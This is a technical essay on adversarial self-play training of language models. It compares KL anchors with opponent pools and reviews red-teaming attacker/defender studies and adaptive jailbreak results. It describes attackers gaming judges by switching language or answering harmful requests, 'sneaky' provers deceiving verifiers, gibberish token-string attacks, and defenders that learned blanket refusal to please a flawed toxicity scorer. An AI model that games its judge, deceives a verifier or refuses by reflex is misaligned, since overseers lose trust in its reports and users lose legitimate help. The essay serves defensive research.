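Keeping the best of 16 samples moves the output distribution at most 1.8 nats of KL divergence from the model that generated them. A KL penalty with coefficient τ = 0.005 would reduce the reward for that shift by at most 0.009. If an exploit already appears in a handful of samples, an anchor loose enough to allow useful learning will also allow the exploit.

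Zhou also gives a limit on the damage, since the gap is at most one minus the solver's accuracy. A judge can wrongly accept only wrong answers, so a solver that is right 95% of the time can gain at most five percentage points by deception, while one that is right 40% of the time can gain up to 60. Exploits can therefore gain the most on the hard tasks where a developer most needs the judge.

### Training the verifier too

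A frozen judge gives the players a fixed target. In prover-verifier games, the verifier also learns, usually with access to the right answers.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates finding an answer from explaining it. A solver produces the answer, and a "faithful translator" turns it into a proof that the verifier can check. A "sneaky translator" receives the right answer so that it can avoid it, and writes a convincing proof of a wrong one. The verifier learns to tell the two kinds of proof apart. The paper proves that the players are at equilibrium exactly when the faithful translator preserves the solver's answer and the verifier accepts proofs of right answers and rejects proofs of wrong ones.

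In the game that the theorem covers, the verifier commits to its policy first and the translators respond optimally, but an anchored sneaky translator doesn't. If a false proof would fool the verifier but its KL penalty would exceed the reward, the translator doesn't produce it, and the verifier never learns to reject it. The anchored game can therefore be at equilibrium while the verifier is still unsound.

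*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes limiting false acceptance for every possible prover from limiting average error over a set of tasks. In an earlier approach it describes, Self-Proving Models, a hand-specified verifier must be sound against every prover, while the trained model only has to convince it on average. In anchored training, the developer observes only the average error, and only against provers that stay near μ.

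A written rule can sometimes replace the judge. In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, an attacker tries to make a defender say a secret word, and a program checks whether the word appeared, so neither player can win by persuading a judge. Most alignment goals can't be checked this way, and even simple rules have cases that their designers didn't foresee.

### Filters against cheating

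Attacker and defender games also need a judge, and developers have had to add explicit rules to keep it from being gamed. *Learning to Attack and Defend* used larger KL weights than most of the other runs but still added several automatic checks.

One check catches an attacker that answers the harmful request itself instead of writing a prompt for the defender, which the researchers call a common failure in multi-turn training. It sets the prompt score to zero when the attacker's text contains signs of an answer, such as code blocks or numbered lists. The KL penalty barely discourages this failure and may even encourage it, because the reference model is an ordinary assistant whose most natural response is to answer the question.

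Another check sets the defender's reward to zero if more than 30% of its letters are non-Latin when the request was in English. Without it, the defender could evade the scorer by changing language. The paper doesn't test removing the checks, so it doesn't show how often each kind of cheating would have occurred.

Wallace and colleagues needed similar protection for GPT-Red. Programs and language models check that each attack changes only what a real outsider could edit, and invalid attacks receive no reward. For attempts to elicit harmful answers, they added two more filters. One rejects attacks that already contain the forbidden material and merely ask the defender to translate or reformat it. The other rejects attacks that don't look like a plausible conversation with a user.

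Like the KL penalty in Language Self-Play, the plausibility filter keeps attacks close to natural text. The filter's boundary is fixed, but a large enough reward can outweigh a KL penalty.

Even with the filters, attackers commonly exploited ambiguous cases in which a defender's reasonable response would violate the literal wording of its instructions. In one case, a rule against pictograms and symbols led the automatic grader to count an ordinary reply in Chinese as a failure. The attacker won without exposing any real weakness, and the defender lost reward for a sensible reply.

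### Strong players with narrow weaknesses

Even with a perfect judge, a strong player can have a weakness that its training opponents never tested. The best-known example comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

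It did so even though ordinary amateurs could beat it. It steered games into unusual positions in which KataGo misjudged whether a large group of stones was safe. Human experts learned to use the same method without a computer's help.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three repairs: training on hand-built examples of the dangerous positions, training repeatedly against new adversaries, and changing the neural network's design. Some of the repaired programs resisted the old attacks, but all of them lost to newly trained adversaries. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the same basic idea, so the programs had learned to recognise particular attacks without correcting the underlying misjudgement.

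KataGo's self-play didn't use a KL anchor to a human policy, so we can't tell from this case whether an anchor would have helped. The case does show that a player can improve for years and beat almost everyone while remaining highly exploitable. KataGo didn't face this adversary in self-play because its copies were playing to win ordinary games, which didn't require such strange moves.

#### Adaptive attacks on language models

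Research on defended language models has since followed a similar course. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted their attacks to each defence, using gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

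Those defences didn't come from anchored self-play, so the study is evidence more about how to test defences than about anchors. A defence that stops a fixed list of attacks may be useless against an attacker who has studied it.

Self-play trains a model against opponents that adapt, and the results for GPT-5.6 are better. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on kinds of task it had not seen in this training. Its resistance exceeded 50% on every test and reached 89% on the best. In a separate exercise, GPT-Red could query each model and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6, even without the extra protections of a deployed system. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection that people wrote for a 2025 competition.

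These tests were weaker than the one that defeated the repaired Go programs, where researchers trained new attackers against the finished programs. The human attackers wrote their prompts before GPT-5.6 existed and couldn't adapt to it. GPT-Red could adapt within an exercise, but it had not trained against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues don't report training a new attacker against the finished model, and they describe robustness as "far from solved".

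One of their results suggests that such an attacker would be more dangerous. When they trained only the attacker, it improved mainly against the defender it was training on and did worse against others. That is a drawback for a general testing tool, but not for someone who wants to break one particular model.

### The attacker outside training

The proofs that anchored self-play converges cover only opponents subject to a KL penalty. An outside attacker has no such constraint, so the proofs don't show that the finished defender is safe.

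Suppose a 20-token string looks like gibberish and μ gives each token a probability of one in 100,000. An attacker that always produced this string would have a KL divergence of 230 nats from μ. Even at τ = 0.005, the penalty would be 1.15, which is more than the largest possible gain, so an anchored attacker would never settle on the string. But an outsider can find such strings with an optimisation method that doesn't sample from a language model. Wallace and colleagues note that these methods often need access to the target's internal workings and have difficulty transferring to new models. They regard such methods as complementary to their own approach.

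Less exotic attacks can also be missed in training. Tava's runs each produced 36,864 attacks. If the attacker writes a particular effective attack once in ten million tries, that attack has about a 0.4% chance of appearing in such a run. An outsider who thinks of it can use it every time and publish it.

An attacker can exploit a model without training against it. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a 14-billion-parameter attacker trained for multi-turn conversations with GPT-4.1 succeeded between 82% and 93% of the time against three smaller models that it had not trained against. That attacker was trained with a KL penalty, so removing the penalty might make such attackers even stronger.

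This gap would remain even if the anchor prevented cycling as fully as its supporters claim. The smooth learning curves, the cross-play matrix without loops and the convergence of the current policy describe only the players that took part, so they can't reveal a strategy that none of those players used.

### Whether the anchor preserves quality

A supporter of anchoring could fairly reply that the KL penalty was meant to keep the model's writing intelligible, its general abilities intact and its training stable, not to make it unbreakable. The penalty has done better at those aims, but the evidence is mixed.

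Anchoring succeeds most clearly in preference self-play, where Tang and colleagues' anchored models scored several points higher than models trained by the same method without an anchor. Kuba and colleagues also credit the KL penalty with keeping the Challenger's instructions meaningful, but they didn't run the game without it, and their Solver still came to answer everyone with Python code.

The adversarial runs are harder to interpret. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, the defender trained against the larger attacker kept nearly all its general knowledge, scoring 73.3% on the MMLU benchmark, down from 73.5% before training. It also followed instructions as well as before. But on one test, the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests it answered fell from 99.2% to 88.8%. Half of its training requests were harmless and rewarded helpful answers, which probably also protected its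 abilities. The researchers removed other parts of their method one at a time, but never the KL penalty.

In the same paper, a defender trained with Self-RedTeam did less well, falling from 89.9% to 80.0% on a set of science questions and from 31.3% to 25.9% on following instructions. The published version of Self-RedTeam uses a KL weight of 0.01. If this defender was trained with that weight, the anchor was too weak to preserve quality by itself.

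Developers seem to have reached a similar conclusion, since they rarely rely on the KL penalty alone. The penalty limits how far a model drifts from μ. To keep particular abilities, developers also add rewards for helpfulness or quality and mix in ordinary training tasks.

Correcting the judge is better than raising τ, because it removes the reward for the exploit without suppressing improvements. If an exploit appears in 1% of μ's outputs and gains 0.1 of reward, keeping it below 5% of the trained model's outputs would require a τ of at least 0.06. That is about eight times the value Munos and colleagues chose for summarisation, and it would suppress equally rare improvements just as much.

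A developer can measure weaknesses in the defender that the anchor hides by freezing the finished model and training a new attacker against it with no KL penalty. Repeating the training from several different starting models keeps one collapsed run from deciding the result. The attacker's success rate is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better attacker may exist. After each repair the developer has to train another attacker from scratch, because the repaired Go programs looked safe against the old attacker.

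## Opponent pools compared with anchoring

A developer who trains a new attacker after each repair can keep the old attackers and continue training the defender against all of them. Such an opponent pool can hold past versions of a player or different models that train in parallel. A KL anchor needs fewer models, but it generally can't replace a pool because it pulls the policy towards one fixed point, whatever the opponents do. With a pool, the policy still trains against old strategies, so it loses reward if it forgets how to beat them.

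### Replying to past opponents

Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, a player's first opponent played rock and the next played paper. The best reply to the latest opponent is scissors. Against an even mix of the two, scissors averages 0 because it beats paper but loses to rock, while paper averages 0.5 because it beats rock and draws with paper. If the pool holds all three moves equally, every reply averages 0 and the player has no reason to switch.

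Replying to only a few recent versions slows the cycle but doesn't stop it. In self-play, a learner that always replies to its latest version plays rock, paper, scissors and then rock again. If it replies to its last two versions, it plays rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, rock, and the cycle takes six rounds instead of three. In fictitious play, the learner replies to its whole history, and each move's share of the rounds approaches a third. But the learner still plays one move at a time and keeps switching.

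The equations for rock-paper-scissors show why averaging isn't enough. Without an anchor, the log-probabilities after time T are T × A × (the average of all past opponents), plus the starting values. Multiplicative weights is therefore already a softened best reply to the whole past, a link that *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* also notes. It circles anyway, because the factor T makes the reply sharper and sharper. With an anchor towards a uniform reference, once the starting values have faded,

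θ(T) ≈ (1/τ) × A × (average of past opponents, with recent ones weighted more)

The sharpness and memory length now stay at 1/τ. At τ = 0.1, the memory covers about 10 units of time, slightly less than one cycle.

In theory, an anchored learner's log-probabilities serve as a kind of opponent pool. But a neural network can overwrite that memory when it learns something else, whereas stored opponents don't change.

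Training against a pool also rewards general skill, which training against only the latest opponent may not. In the earlier game with two attacks, attack A makes a harmful request look harmless and attack B makes a harmless request look harmful. Against an attacker that uses only A, a defender that refuses whenever in doubt does as well as one that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Against a pool with equal numbers of A and B, the defender that refuses when in doubt wins half its games, while the one that can tell the requests apart wins them all. Anchoring does not encourage this skill unless the reference model already has it.

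### GPT-Red with one defender and with many

Wallace and colleagues don't say how often their attacker collapsed in the preliminary runs with a single defender. Using many defenders, especially ones that resisted different kinds of attack, encouraged the attacker to probe each one for its particular weaknesses.

As a demonstration, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine frozen defenders, then tried the attacks it had found against one defender on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, which suggests that the attacker had not settled on one attack that beat every defender. Chance could explain some of these failures, since an attack that worked once may fail on a second try against the same model.

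This attacker can specialise because it can test drafts on the defender before submitting one. Without such tests, an attacker doesn't know which pool member it faces, so it needs an attack that does well on average. A pool might then push it back towards a single widely effective attack. The nine defenders were frozen, so the demonstration is evidence about attacker collapse, not about cycling.

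### Loops between programs in Core War

Core War is a programming game in which programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make one another crash. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write and modify warriors. In each round, they searched for a new champion that did well against the champions of the previous K rounds. They repeated this from 96 different starting warriors.

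When K grew from 1 to 10, the number of three-way loops among champions fell by 77%. The method itself causes part of this reduction, because a loop requires an older champion to beat a newer one, and a search with a long history selects directly against new champions that lose to older ones.

Results against 317 human-written warriors are a more independent measure. At every history length, including K = 1, champions from later rounds beat or drew with a larger share of these warriors than earlier champions did. Loops and general improvement can therefore occur in the same run.

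These experiments did not train the language model further, so there was no KL anchor. Every modification came from the same pretrained model, and loops were still common at K = 1. This is weak evidence against the idea that a shared pretrained prior is enough to prevent cycling, because pretraining had given the model almost no knowledge of the game. The warriors it wrote without any search beat only 1.7% of human-written warriors on average.

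The researchers also ran single-round searches that each targeted one of 294 human warriors. Together, the resulting specialists beat or drew with 96.3% of the human warriors, but the average specialist beat or drew with only 27.9%, so programs trained against one opponent generalized poorly to others.

### Building a pool with GRTS

Training equally against every opponent in the pool wastes effort on those from which the learner no longer learns anything. Policy-space response oracles, a method from game theory, calculates how often to use each opponent. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) adapts this method to red-teaming as the Gamified Red Teaming Solver (GRTS).

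1. Start with one attacker, fine-tuned on examples of attacks, and one defender, an ordinary chat model. Both had 3 billion parameters.
2. Play every attacker against every defender in three-round conversations. A separate model scores how toxic the defender's replies are.
3. Treat the table of scores as a small game in which each side chooses a model. Its approximate equilibrium gives the share of games that each model should play.
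4. Train a new attacker against frozen defenders drawn in those shares, with a bonus for differing from the attackers already in the pool. Train a new defender against frozen attackers in a similar way, without the bonus.
5. Add both models to the pools, play the missing matches and go back to step 3.

In rock-paper-scissors, a pool that starts with rock adds paper. When only rock and paper are available, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so the next addition is scissors. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No new reply gains anything against that mix, so the method stops.

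The solution is a mixture of the models in the pool, each of which plays a single move. A red team can use such a mixture directly by running all its attackers. A developer with a pool of defenders would have to pick one at random for each conversation or train a single model to imitate the mixture.

Each new attacker starts from the original fine-tuned model, so drift doesn't build up from round to round. Even without a KL penalty, the starting model therefore has a lasting influence that it lacks in ordinary self-play.

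Measured exploitability, which is only a lower bound on the true value, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale over 15 rounds. Ma and colleagues also compared GRTS with models trained against only one fixed opponent. Positive scores in the table mean harmful replies.

| Attacker | Defender | Average toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against a fixed attacker | −9.65 |
| From GRTS | Trained against a fixed attacker | +7.43 |
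| Trained against a fixed defender | Fixed | +10.02 |
| Trained against a fixed defender | From GRTS | −6.90 |

Each specialist performed very well against a fixed opponent but lost badly to a model from GRTS. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the opponent pool, because GRTS also included the diversity bonus and trained many more models.

Ma and colleagues say their game has the spinning-top shape, with most of its loops at middling strength. They cite the variance of the payoffs, which rose and then fell during training. Changes in the gap between strong and weak models could produce the same pattern, so counting loops in the payoff table would be a better test.

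### Past opponents and an anchor in SPIN

In 2024, *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* made an early attempt to combine opponent pools with anchoring. It modified SPIN, which trains a model to prefer human-written responses to its own, by adding a penalty on distance from the original model and an option to draw the model's responses from several past versions.

That anchor was weak. Distance from the original model received 5% of the total KL weight, and distance from the previous version received the other 95%. When the original model's share exceeded 20%, the policy stayed too close to its starting point to improve much.

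After three rounds with Gemma-2B, mixing the last two versions averaged 47.6 on six benchmarks, compared with 46.7 for using only the latest. More than half of the difference came from a grade-school math test. The two runs were already 1.1 points apart on that test after the first round, when their training was still identical, so some of the final 3.1-point gap may be noise. Averaging over every past version seemed to help with writing and science questions but slightly hurt reasoning.

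Because SPIN's targets are fixed, the experiment says little about strategy cycling.

### Separate players with separate anchors

AdvGame, from *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025), uses anchors instead of an opponent pool. It trains separate attacker and defender models simultaneously, each with a KL penalty of weight 0.1 towards its own reference policy. The rewards are on a log-odds scale, so for closely matched responses that weight is equivalent to a τ of about 0.025 in win-rate units.

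Separate references let the developer choose a suitable anchor for each role. In the Qwen experiments, both players started from the same instruction-tuned model. The safety-trained Llama model refused to write attacks, so the attacker in those experiments started from a version with its refusals removed. If that version was also the attacker's reference, as the starting model usually is, the anchor would no longer have pulled the attacker towards refusing.

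Paulus and colleagues argue that the anchored game has exactly one equilibrium. The defender sees each prompt before answering, so its best answer doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt. The attacker then has one best policy against those answers.

This holds if the prompt reveals whether the original request was harmful. If the same words could come from a harmful or a harmless request, the best answer depends on which is more common, and the attacker can change that. The argument also depends on the defender being able to set its answer to each prompt independently, which a neural network can't do. An opponent pool directly addresses the forgetting that can result.

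AdvGame does use the recent past in one way, by generating training text from running averages of both players' weights instead of from the current models. The table shows attack success rates on three safety tests for the Qwen defender.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker learns only the output format | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
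| Current weights instead of averages | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The moving average mattered more than training the attacker. But it isn't a substitute for an opponent pool, because a decay rate of 0.95, as usually defined, gives it a memory of only about 20 updates in runs of up to 1,000. It probably helped by smoothing out sudden changes. These scores describe the final defender, so they can't show whether the players cycled during training.

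The finished defender resisted new attacks that adapted to it, but less well when they used token search. The success rate of PAIR, which writes readable prompts, fell from 45.0% against the original model to 7.2% against the defender. The success rate of GCG, which searches for effective strings of tokens, fell only from 61.6% to 25.3%. The anchors keep both players near readable text, as Paulus and colleagues intended, so a pool of attackers with the same anchor would leave the defender with the same weakness.

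### What each method costs

An anchor requires keeping one frozen model in memory, which takes 14 GB for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each. It also requires calculating the reference probability of each response, which takes less compute than generating the response. If training changes only an adapter (a small set of added weights), switching the adapter off gives the reference model, so the extra memory is close to zero.

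Twenty full copies of the same model would take up 280 GB, which is easy to store on disk but hard to fit in GPU memory. Adapters help here too, and Ma and colleagues used them. A pool doesn't require more training games, because the learner can face one member at a time, but each game against an old opponent leaves one fewer against the latest.

GRTS needs a lot of computation because it trains a new model for each side in every round. Training each model takes about 20,000 three-round conversations, so 15 rounds of GRTS take about 600,000, 30 times as many as training a single attacker against a fixed defender. By then each side has 16 models and the payoff table has 256 pairings. To save computation in Core War, Kumar and colleagues used 96 of the 294 starting warriors for the runs with several rounds.

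Developers can train a defender on old attacks stored as text, much as R-Diverse stored old questions. This takes fewer resources than using old attacker models, but stored text can't adapt to the defender's replies in a longer conversation. Training an attacker against old defenders requires the models themselves, because they have to answer its attacks.

The main drawback of an anchor is its bias towards the reference policy, which more compute doesn't remove. A pool has no such built-in bias. Its gaps in coverage can shrink as it grows, but only if the new members use new strategies, since twenty attackers that have all converged on the same attack are little better than one.

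### Which failures each method addresses

| Failure | Opponent pool | Fixed KL anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy cycling | Rewards policies that also beat old opponents, but the current policy may keep moving | Damps the cycle if τ is large enough for the step size |
| Forgetting old attacks | Addresses it directly | Helps only if the reference resists them |
| Attacker collapse | Helps if the defenders have different weaknesses | Helps little at the strengths developers have used |
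| Exploiting the judge | Doesn't help if every member has the same judge | Helps if the exploit is rare under μ and τ is large |
| Narrow exploits | Helps if some member finds and uses them | Can hide them |
| Unreadable text and lost abilities | Doesn't address them | Limits them |

Even when a pool contains a narrow exploit, the defender may seldom meet it. If one of 20 equally common attackers uses an exploit in 1% of its games, the defender sees it about once in 2,000 games. GRTS can give that attacker a larger share, but only if the exploit noticeably affects the attacker's average score.

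In Ma and colleagues' runs, all the players earned reward from the same flawed toxicity model, and adding more players to the pool would not have corrected it. The defenders learned to open with "As an AI language model" and refuse, because the toxicity model rewarded it. Some attacks ended in strings of stray symbols, which the researchers count as a sign of diversity but which could equally be drift. When they trained the toxicity model on a tenth of the data, the game became much less stable and collapse became more severe.

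Using both an opponent pool and an anchor, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar, makes the most sense in long runs where both sides keep learning and the judge is a model. The anchor keeps the players' outputs close to text that the judge can score, and the pool keeps training the defender against old attacks. Ma and colleagues suggest training defenders with a KL penalty and an extra loss on pretraining text.

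An ordinary reward model rules out loops in preference self-play, so a pool adds little and the anchor mainly limits over-optimisation. If a program can reliably check the result, as in a game about leaking a PIN, exploiting the judge is a smaller danger, and a varied pool is the better use of a limited budget. A weak anchor may still be worthwhile to keep the attacks readable.

The case for combining opponent pools and anchoring rests mostly on these mechanisms, because none of these experiments varied the two separately while both players were learning. A developer could run the same game with neither method, with each alone, and with both, then compare the cross-play matrices and how well each final defender does against a new attacker trained without a KL penalty.
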